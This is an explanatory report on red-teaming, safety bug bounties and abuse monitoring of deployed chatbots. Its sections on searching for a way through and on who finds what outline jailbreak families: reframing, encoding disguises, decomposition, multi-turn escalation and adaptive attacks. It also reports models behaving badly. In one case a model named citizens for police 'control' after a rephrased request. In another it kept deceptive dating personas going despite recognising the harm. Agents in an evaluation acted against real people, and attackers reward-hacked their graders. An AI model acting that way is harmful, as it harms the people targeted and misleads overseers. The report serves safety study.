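# Red-Teaming, Bug Bounties and Abuse Reporting for Deployed Generative AI

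## What are providers trying to stop, and what counts as a jailbreak?

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code, images or other media on request. Providers that run these systems for the public, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), publish rules on what customers may do. They back those rules with safeguards, which are measures to prevent, detect or respond to harmful use. A jailbreak, which some sources call a "bypass", is a way of using a system that gets past its safeguards and obtains help they are meant to block. Providers expect people to look for jailbreaks, so they have testers look first, invite outsiders to report what they find, and monitor traffic for abuse. They publish some of what they learn.

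### The kinds of abuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sorts the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means covertly training a rival model on Claude's answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) presents case studies of romance scams and other frauds, the targeting of individuals, and covert influence operations.

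Fraud consists largely of conversation, which chatbots can produce cheaply. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has banned accounts in a scam campaign centered on Poipet, Cambodia, whose operators used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and scams involving fake police. A joint investigation by the Associated Press and "Frontline", published in ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), found that technology from American companies plays a key role in industrializing fraud. Cyberattackers use AI for more technical help. Anthropic says one Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.

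Weapons cases are rarer and harder to interpret. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket, then returned within hours of a failed test firing to work out what had gone wrong. The biology cases involve working scientists whose research could be used for medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

Sexual images of children are a separate category because the images themselves are illegal and providers report them to the authorities. Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic's published figures on this material cover what users upload. Sexual images of real adults made without their consent are mainly a problem for systems that generate or edit images.

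Influence operations use AI to run fake news sites, fake commenters and fake experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian case. The Russian operation involved a sham research center in Latin America, but much of what the center published seems to have been original research by local employees who didn't know whom they worked for, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). AI was one tool among several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models for different steps. A single provider may therefore see only part of an operation.

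The list includes harms to the public, such as fraud and the surveillance of dissidents, as well as harms to the provider. Distillation harms the provider first, by letting a competitor copy an expensive model, but Anthropic argues that it also endangers others because the copy does not inherit the original's safeguards.

### Abuse that needs no jailbreak

Much of this activity never triggers a safeguard because each request looks like ordinary work. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to draft price inquiries and tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses, hiding the Russian end users from suppliers. Anthropic calls the separate requests "individually mundane", and ordinary offices do make the same ones. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence campaign whose operators used ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks,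 format data for worksheets and polish their work reports. OpenAI says the models refused to write personal attacks on one of the campaign's targets, but the operators could still use them for clerical work.

Deception can also take place entirely outside the conversation. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with Claude-driven personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026 while the apps advertised real humans. The operator's standing instructions to the model read like those of any companion or role-play product, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or the charging scheme. The model stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including a few in which its reasoning identified the harm.

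In other cases the product allows the request on purpose. Two researchers used Claude for work on venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or poisons. Anthropic's biology classifier, an automated filter, let most of this work through "by design" because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these were experts working on new compounds.

Splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces is a borderline case, and whether to call it a jailbreak is partly a matter of taste. An Iranian operator who asked outright for malicious tools was refused nine times out of ten, but had more success after breaking the work into small web-development tasks. Either way, a provider could fix every known jailbreak and still host a good deal of abuse.

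### The layers of safeguards

Providers use several safeguards, the first of which is training the model to decline harmful requests. Anthropic does this with a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and with human reviewers who reinforce better answers, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Trained refusals can fail when a user keeps trying. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens for police "control".

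Providers also use classifiers, separate automated systems that check requests and outputs during the conversation and flag or block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic builds its own from versions of Claude and can run several at once, each detecting one kind of harm. For known images of child abuse, simpler software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of an uploaded picture and compares it with a database. This catches only images already on file, so detecting new ones requires a classifier. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, hash-matching, blocklists and reasoning models among the company's methods.

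Access controls determine who may use which model, and from where. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is for a small group of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. People steadily evade Anthropic's region blocks and account checks through resellers, false identities and stolen credentials.

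A fourth layer works after the fact, when analysts and automated tools search stored conversations and account data for patterns that no single exchange shows. When a classifier blocked a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible, Anthropic's investigators followed up and found a covert platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company offers no service. This layer depends on records, and the platform had routed its traffic through a service that retained no data, which hid the content.

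Finally, providers act against accounts. OpenAI lists warnings, restrictions and terminations, with a right of appeal. A ban delays a determined abuser. The operator of that covert platform was back within days and soon working from subscriptions under new identities. A ban also doesn't remove what the model has already produced. A consultant who built a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service lost his Claude account, but the system stayed in place.

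In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic calls the stacking of imperfect measures "defense in depth" and says the combination makes the model very difficult to misuse. How much the extra layers help depends on how often they miss the same attacks, which the quality of each layer alone does not show. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that beats all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If the same attacks beat every layer, the second and third add nothing and the share is 10%. The table follows 1,000 attacks through the layers in these two cases and one in between.

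| How the failures relate | Past layer 1 | Past layer 2 | Past layer 3 | Share that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Half of the attacks that beat one layer also beat the next | 100 | 50 | 25 | 2.5% |
| The same attacks beat all three | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10% |

The layers' failures are probably not independent. Refusal training and classifiers both rely on the text of the conversation, so a false but plausible story may get past both, as the dating apps did. Anthropic's classifiers are also related to the model they guard and might share its blind spots. A layer that uses different evidence, such as payment details, network addresses or the volume of traffic across linked accounts, is more likely to catch what the others miss. If all a tester knows is that each layer misses 10% of attacks, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%. To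 measure it more precisely, the tester has to attack the whole stack at once.

### False positives and the safety margin

A false positive is a harmless request or user that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks. Classifiers produce false positives because no boundary cleanly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, especially in "dual-use" fields, where the same knowledge can be used for attack and defense. A provider that widens the boundary beyond plainly harmful requests will catch more of the well-disguised ones but also block more innocent people.

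Anthropic draws it wide on purpose, and calls the extra territory the safety margin: requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sets out four categories of use:

- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware or sabotage of power systems, which the classifiers aim to block entirely.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing (authorized break-ins that check a client's defenses) and writing code that exploits a flaw. Professionals do this daily, but what makes it legitimate is who is asking and with whose permission, which the text of a request can't establish. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block it too.
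- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools already find. The classifiers let many of these requests through and block a large fraction. Most of the safety margin lies here.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging and installing patches, which the classifiers should allow, though some of it falls into the margin as well.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very wide safety margin in biology, blocking almost all biology queries and sending them to a less capable model. The company says it did so knowingly, to avoid delaying the whole model for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the classifier in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Most questions about lab results or symptoms now reach Fable 5, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design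 are still diverted. The 85% figure does not measure how many dangerous requests the narrower filter misses. On that, the company says only that it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The margin also affects how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier but obtains only help that falls within the safety margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous area beyond it, so the help is unlikely to be dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific thing that the safeguards exist to prevent. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. Providers worry about this kind most because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each step of a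 plan. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic said that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor and that nobody had discovered a universal one. It also said that making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

These labels combine how harmful the unlocked help is with how many requests the technique unlocks. A technique could work on many requests that are all harmless. Anthropic's draft severity scores for jailbreaks measure the two separately.

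A "minor" jailbreak can still have consequences. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic judged this a borderline case of routine defensive work, but the report led to US export controls and to the model's suspension for more than two weeks in June 2026.

People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak, since a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and deliver meaningful help. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, considered the model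 jailbroken because it was supposed to have guardrails against cyberattacks and people got around them within days.

The spokesperson's test is stricter than the usage in Anthropic's own post, which counts a minor jailbreak as a jailbreak. The post's broader definition is more useful because it separates whether a safeguard failed from how much harm followed. It also guards against a bias in the labels. The provider decides how wide its safety margin is, and a wider margin means more bypasses fall inside it and count as minor. Anthropic has published its four categories, which at least gives outsiders something to check such a judgment against.

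### Four sources of knowledge

Knowledge of jailbreaks and abuse comes from four sources. One is red-teaming, in which authorized staff, contractors or government testers try to defeat the safeguards so that the provider can fix the weaknesses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards both before and after Anthropic revised them. Red-teaming can show what skilled people can do under test conditions, but not how often anyone does it outside tests.

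A safety bug bounty is a standing offer to reward outsiders who report ways to misuse a system. It is separate from a bounty for ordinary security bugs, such as a login page that leaks data. It draws on many more people than a hired team has, but the provider learns only what participants choose to report.

Most published case studies come from monitoring real use, which shows what people do with a system, whether or not they needed a jailbreak. Monitoring doesn't reveal activity that detection misses, and not every user in a suspicious setting is an abuser. For example, when Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

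Public reports come from people outside the provider's own programs, such as a user who flags an account, a hacker who posts screenshots, or a journalist who interviews scam victims. They are unplanned and vary widely in quality. Some, like Pliny's screenshots, show too little for a reader to judge how serious the finding is. But an investigation like the one by the Associated Press and "Frontline" can follow a fraud to the people who lost money, which a provider can't do from its logs.

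## How do red teams find jailbreaks?

Red teams choose a harm and an attacker to imitate, agree with the provider on access, set goals, and search for attacks that reach them. They then grade the outputs, check how widely each successful attack works, report it, and test again after the fix. Anthropic organized such an exercise for Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards before it released the model on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, covers attacks by the company, security firms, bug-bounty participants and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

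### Choosing the harm and the attacker

Cyberattacks were an obvious harm to test because the model underlying Fable 5, with its safeguards off, turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 88.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model on general release, did so in 8.8%.

Anthropic doesn't think its safeguards are perfect, but it thinks they should be able to withstand leading red-teamers who attack without a break for several days. Attackers that good won't limit themselves to typing prompts into a chat window, so Anthropic's definition of a jailbreak includes custom harnesses (programs that drive a model through a long task) and pipelines of several AI agents.

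OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company profiled likely attackers and looked for the points where its model would save them the most work. OpenAI chose two, searching for software flaws at scale and chaining several flaws into one attack, and built its safeguards and tests around them. Anything a team leaves out at this stage goes untested, even if it does the rest well.

### Agreeing access

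The groups testing Fable 5's safeguards worked on different systems and had different levels of access. UK AISI received the final launch version of the safeguards. Most of the security firms and all the public bounty participants worked on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. Bounty participants had no access through the API, the interface that lets outside software send requests, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could do both.

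A tester who has only the public product faces the same usage limits and risk of a ban as a criminal would. The results are realistic but can be hard to interpret. A ban may end the search just before an attack would have worked, and the tester can't tell from a bare refusal which layer of the system caused it. With higher limits and the ability to rewind a conversation, the tester can try many variations from the same point and find attacks that need long tuning or work only occasionally. Some real attackers get around some of these restrictions by opening many accounts.

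Switching safeguards off helps testers in two ways. First, it gives them a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual refusals, which shows how well the model can do the forbidden task. They can compare a jailbroken answer with that baseline to see whether the attack drew out the model's full capability or only a degraded version of it. Second, disabling one layer of safeguards lets them attack the next. In the biology tests of GPT-5.5, persistent expert jailbreakers could make the model itself fail, but a separate classifier caught the high-priority jailbreaks. Testers limited to the finished product would have seen only a block, and OpenAI wouldn't have learned how much its protection depended on the classifier.

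Knowing how a system is designed helps red teams even more. In a biosecurity exercise with UK AISI, OpenAI shared prototypes of unreleased safeguards, its internal policy guidance and helpful-only models, and turned off selected protections during testing. It also let the testers read the chain of thought of its safety monitors, the written reasoning a monitor model produces as it judges a conversation. A tester can learn from this why a monitor blocked one attempt and what it might fail to catch in the next. The institute's team used what it learned about the design to create attacks.

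An attack that takes a day with deep access might take an outsider months, so the result overstates the immediate danger. Such results are still useful because design details can leak, patient attackers can work some of them out, and a provider can change its safeguards most easily before launch.

Providers decide how much access to give. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards, classifier data and internal security information. A year later it kept its newest model out of the UK's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The UK institute can still test a model after launch, when the public is already using it.

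### Setting the goals

Red teams need specific goals because testers can disagree about whether they have met a vague one, such as "get the model to say something dangerous". For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote a series of realistic tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, developing ransomware or compromising a target system. The tasks ranged in length from a few actions to a long session. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete the tasks Anthropic chose, so testers could attribute a failed attack on Fable 5 to the safeguards rather than to the model's lack of skill.

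By September, Anthropic had tightened the method. Its *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, describes tests in which each task for the automated attacker runs in a sealed-off software environment and has a concrete end state. An automated check confirms whether the model reached that state. OpenAI gave the outside testers of GPT-5.5 a different kind of goal: prompts at the edge of what its policy allows, and rubrics that describe what a harmful answer would contain.

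Isolating the test environment protects people outside the test. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. That evaluation tested models' capabilities rather than their safeguards, but red teams also have agents attempt realistic attacks. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then resumed most of its testing around the start of October after adding the tighter internet controls and live monitoring described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

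### Searching for a way through

Jailbreak techniques fall into a few broad families. Some reframe the request so that it appears to come from someone with a good reason or to be part of a story. Others disguise the text, such as by using a language or encoding that a monitoring model handles badly. Decomposition splits a harmful project into pieces that look innocent, and escalation moves toward the harmful request over many turns. Adaptive attacks can use any of these techniques, revising each attempt in response to the last refusal. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared four families of automated attack on the two models using 7,826 harmful requests. It found that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the jailbreaks that still worked, while fixed disguises had almost stopped working.

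Red teams often develop attacks in stages. UK AISI's team attacked Fable 5 with manual and automated methods and had cybersecurity experts probe it. Within a few hours, the team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the team had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks, in which the model uses software tools over many turns, and sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps. The team could not yet reliably get the model to finish long tasks, and was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released Fable 5.

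This gap between answers and actions matters more than it did when chatbots only produced text. An agent that completes every step of an attack can replace a skilled person, while a model that explains one step leaves the rest to the user. Long tasks also give the safeguards more chances to detect an attack. The security firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past the classifiers and failed. It found that the classifiers responded to the pattern of the operation once enough pieces had appeared together, as well as to risky keywords.

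### Grading what comes back

A reply that isn't a refusal may still be wrong, harmless or useless, so testers have to grade it. When a task has a definite end state, a script can do most of the grading. An AI attacker can sometimes pass the script's check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic uses another model to catch this.

Written answers are harder to check, and researchers often ask other AI models to judge them. The Italian researchers at first counted an attack as successful if at least two of three models agreed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a later version that added Fable 5.1, required at least four of five. The stricter rule removes more false successes but probably also loses some real ones.

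Reading the full transcript can change whether a reported break counts as a jailbreak. Trajectory Labs, another outside testing company, spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks, which Anthropic then reviewed. In one, the model identified a flaw and patched it, which the rules permit. In the other ten, the testers split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four did only because a second, less capable model supplied the steps that turned the material into a weapon.

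Anthropic treats these four as weak evidence against its safeguards because it expects less capable models to do about as well unaided. That is plausible, and easy to test by running those models alone on the same tasks. Until someone does, it remains possible that Fable 5.1 contributed the difficult parts in a harmless-looking form. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it is judging attacks on its own product against a policy it wrote.

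### Checking whether a success generalizes

A jailbreak may work only for a particular task, wording or version of the safeguards, so testers try the same technique on others. Trajectory Labs found a strategy that got Opus 4.8, protected by Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. The company had developed the strategy on an earlier version of those safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Its jailbreaks for several simpler tasks did not work on other tasks.

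UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 passed a much harder test. The jailbreak drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in long sessions where the model acts as an agent, but this result covers only the list of queries that OpenAI drew up.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes a jailbreak's breadth, meaning the range of requests it works on, from its depth, meaning whether it works only for a single exchange or also for long conversations and extended agent tasks. UK AISI's first jailbreak of Fable 5 worked on a range of cyber questions but had little depth, so a test that used only single questions would have overstated its power.

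### Reporting and retesting

The team then gives the provider enough detail to reproduce the attack. The provider changes the safeguards, and the team tries again. After UK AISI reported a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several updates, but the version it sent back for retesting had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak that outside experts had found in separate campaigns.

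Replaying old attacks tests only whether those attacks still work. A small variation may get through, so a proper retest also needs a search for new attacks. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the attacks on GPT-5.6 that UK AISI reported before launch, but the institute expected further work to find similar ones, according to the security company Penligent's summary of the system card. OpenAI checked its later model, GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then ran its newest automated attackers against it.

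### Who finds what

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) describes what Microsoft's AI red team learned from testing about 100 products. Simple handwritten attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimized ones. The team used automation to test more broadly and relied on people for judgment, especially in specialist subjects, unfamiliar languages and cultures, and conversations with users in distress. It also attacked whole products, because an old flaw in the surrounding software could do as much damage as a jailbroken model.

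Domain experts can recognize when a model's help is dangerous. A biologist, unlike a layperson, can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work. Experts also notice when a safeguard blocks legitimate users, which a tester focused only on breaking in has no reason to look for. OpenAI's advisers on cyber risk, for example, pointed out that much authorized vulnerability research should stay available when researchers confine it to systems they own, open-source code or lab environments. But knowing a subject doesn't make someone good at manipulating a model. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, its team included both biosecurity specialists and AI red-teamers.

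Skilled generalists know how models fail and can move between subjects. They find framings and inconsistencies that a specialist might miss. The testing firm ALICE could not get the model to complete any of Anthropic's tasks, but it found uneven blocking around borderline requests, which helps a provider see where its boundary is unclear. Generalists are less able to judge whether a technical answer is correct, and they tend to reuse what has worked before.

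The Fable 5 exercise shows the limits of reusing known jailbreaks. An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on the launch safeguards and got no help with any harmful single-question cyber request. UK AISI attacked the same safeguards and within hours had a new jailbreak that got the model to answer such requests. The two groups may have graded answers differently or asked different questions, but the simplest explanation is that providers have already seen the public attacks and defended against them. Providers can use a library of known jailbreaks to catch careless mistakes, but they learn little from it about what an inventive attacker could do.

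Government institutes benefit from working across companies. UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced systems by late 2025 and could apply lessons from one provider's product to the next. It can obtain non-public access, and it doesn't sell the models it tests. But it concentrates on national security and public safety, which leaves out much everyday abuse, and it often works to the provider's launch schedule. It described its Fable 5 findings as interim results from a "compressed testing window".

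AI attackers can make many attempts and keep going for a long time. Anthropic built one from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, gave it up to 400 turns per attempt, and let it go back to an earlier point after a block. It could break a task into small pieces, as a human attacker might, but it got Fable 5 to complete only 5% of the tasks. That figure may be low partly because Anthropic also trained its cyber classifiers on attacks from internal automated red-teamers, which may have made them especially good at stopping this type of attacker. Trajectory Labs spent about five days using an automated method that UK AISI had published in February 2026, and got some single answers but no universal jailbreak.

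Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100, an older AI chip, for about 80 years. It planned to continue the search after launch, at a scale few human teams could match. But according to Penligent, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours.

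AI now does much better than people in at least one kind of test, prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent acts against its own user. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. Misuse jailbreaks differ because the user is the attacker and someone must judge whether the resulting help is dangerous. The result is therefore good evidence that AI can search well for attacks when success is easy to check, but weaker evidence for subjects such as biology, where checking may take an expert or a laboratory.

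Red teams are also combining human and automated search. The security company Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques people had used in its public contests. Shade can then try new human ideas at a scale no person could manage.

### How long it takes

UK AISI often summarizes its results as the time its experts needed to find a strong universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak must extract forbidden information with roughly the accuracy of a similar model without safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two unnamed models released six months apart. For biological misuse requests, experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older model and more than seven hours to jailbreak the newer one. By then, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

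The roughly 40-fold rise in time reflects real progress, but part of it comes from how the time is measured. The team broke the older model with an attack that was already public, but had to develop a new one for the newer model. Blocking a single known attack can therefore add hours to the result. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team does this work at the institute, calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the team's skill, its stock of earlier attacks and the access it has.

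The gain was also uneven. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across recent models from different providers, the times ranged from around 30 minutes to five hours. Anyone who can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off the monitors around it. More capable models were not much safer by default. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard test of ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute attributes most of the improvement to the effort companies put into particular defenses.

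The 2026 system cards add two results, both for cyberattacks.

| Model | Harm | Expert time | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed older model (2024–2025) | Biological misuse | About 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a known public attack |
| Unnamed newer model, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, using a new attack |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Cyberattack | 6 hours | Forbidden content on all the malicious queries supplied, including in agent tasks |
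| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Cyberattack | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
| Claude Fable 5, same attack extended | Cyberattack | About 2 more days | Some malicious steps in agent tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones |

These rows do not form a single trend, because the type of harm and the work the attack must get the model to do both change halfway down. Even the two cyber results are hard to compare. UK AISI warned that its times for Fable 5 don't measure the model's robustness relative to others, because the team had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. Still, Fable 5 resisted complete agent tasks for longer than GPT-5.5 did, which fits Anthropic's decision to weight its classifier training toward such tasks.

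A model can also look strong in one test and weak in another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research group FAR.AI reported that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had held up under its test conditions, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each been broken for under $300. UK AISI had reportedly broken the same GPT-5.6 generation in every round before launch. Both findings can be true, because a defense that stops a cheap attack may still fail against a government team with more skill and better access. Davies expects attacks to keep growing more complex, because his team has built more sophisticated ones each time defenders have made progress.

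## What does a red-team result prove?

FAR.AI and UK AISI could reach opposite results on GPT-5.6 without either being wrong, because a red-team result describes what certain attackers achieved against one version of a system, with the tools, access and time they had. A successful attack proves that the system's safeguards can be bypassed, but a failed one is harder to interpret. Even a simple success rate depends on what the testers counted and how they graded it.

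### Success per attempt and per goal

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain the blocked help, and testers can count either attempts or goals. Suppose they have 50 harmful goals and try each one 100 times. The rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by 5,000, and the rate per goal is the number of goals reached at least once divided by 50. The rate per goal is closer to what an attacker cares about, since someone who can retry needs to succeed only once.

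The success rate per attempt can be far lower than the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A provider could truthfully report either 1% or 63% for the same system.

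Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will break each of 54 models. In November 2026, its test of chemical-weapons safeguards put that chance at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The table shows what those rates would mean for a persistent attacker if attempts were independent.

| Chance per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
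|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 13% | 76% |
| 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 44% | 99.7% |

Gemini 4 Neon is about four times as likely to break as GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt, but only about 1.3 times as likely after 100 attempts. The number of attempts an attacker gets therefore matters a great deal. A provider can keep it low by banning accounts quickly, at least until the attacker opens new ones.

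Real attempts are rarely independent, so these figures are only a guide. If attempts always succeed for 1% of goals and never for the rest, trying each goal 100 times still reaches only 1% of them. If there are instead 100 different techniques and exactly one works for each goal, the success rate per attempt is again 1%, but an attacker who tries all 100 reaches every goal. Testers who want to know how a system holds up against persistence have to measure the share of goals reached at several numbers of attempts.

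Some red-team reports state how many attempts or how large a budget the attacker had. In a baseline test without any jailbreak, FAR.AI sent each harmful request to a model ten times and counted the model as complying if any of the ten answers was harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well the model, without its surrounding classifiers, resists attackers with different budgets. OpenAI warns that the results vary more at high budgets, where both the model and the program grading it have to withstand every attack.

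### When the grader is wrong

That warning applies to most large tests, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI measured its automated graders' error rates. Three graders built on a small OpenAI model scored each answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was and how many expected harmful details it contained. An attack counted as a success only if the answer passed all three. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labeled 600 answers by hand. The graders had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

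These two errors distort the results for weak and strong systems differently. If the true success rate is *r*, graders with those error rates will report about 0.764*r* + 0.023(1 − *r*). A system that breaks half the time will appear to break 39% of the time, and one that never breaks will appear to break 2.3% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, the reported rate is 3%, and three-quarters of the reported successes are mistakes. Such a grader makes a system look worse than it is when the true rate is below about 9%, and better when it is above that. The error rates vary by model and subject, so a tester can't apply this correction to someone else's results. But a published rate of 1% or 2% means little without the grader's error rate.

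When graders miss successful attacks, they can also miss universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the goals in one domain, such as biology. Its graders missed a third of the real successes in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology goal would score about 67% and fail to qualify. They probably weren't spread evenly, since vague answers are easier to miss, and some hand-built attacks did qualify in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, FAR.AI's random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of its four main models, and the grading misses make that result weaker evidence that none exists.

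Human labelers also make mistakes. FAR.AI's reviewers looked again, without seeing either verdict, at the 84 answers where the graders and the human labels disagreed, and overturned 18 of the human labels.

A jailbreak correctly counted as a success may still give an attacker poor help. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. Some jailbreaks disguise a request so heavily that the model performs worse. Anthropic researchers tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions, and its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Other jailbreaks barely reduce the model's performance. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under OpenAI's best automated jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Counting jailbreaks doesn't capture this difference,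 so testers also need to measure how much of the model's ability remains.

### Blocking harmless requests

A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Testers therefore need to report false positives alongside successful attacks, ideally at the same settings.

For example, in OpenAI's biology tests of the model's trained refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol handled 94.3% of severe requests safely, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It also answered 98.9% of harmless requests without refusing too much, up from 91.7%. The results on harmful requests alone look like a small step backward, but someone who saw both sets might prefer the new model, especially since other safeguards back up the refusals.

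Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced an index that scores models on whether they refuse harmful requests, including under common attack techniques, and whether they answer harmless ones. Combining the two penalizes models that refuse everything, but a model that refuses too much can score about the same as one that refuses too little, so readers also need the separate figures.

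The share of all traffic that a system refuses is a poor substitute for a false-positive rate. It includes requests the system was right to refuse, and most traffic has nothing to do with dangerous subjects. A classifier could refuse one request in 2,000 overall and still block a large share of a virologist's legitimate requests.

### Finding nothing

In December 2025, Anthropic tested a classifier system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and the system refused one request in 2,000. The company also had people attack the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which are among the best-documented cases of red-teamers finding almost nothing.

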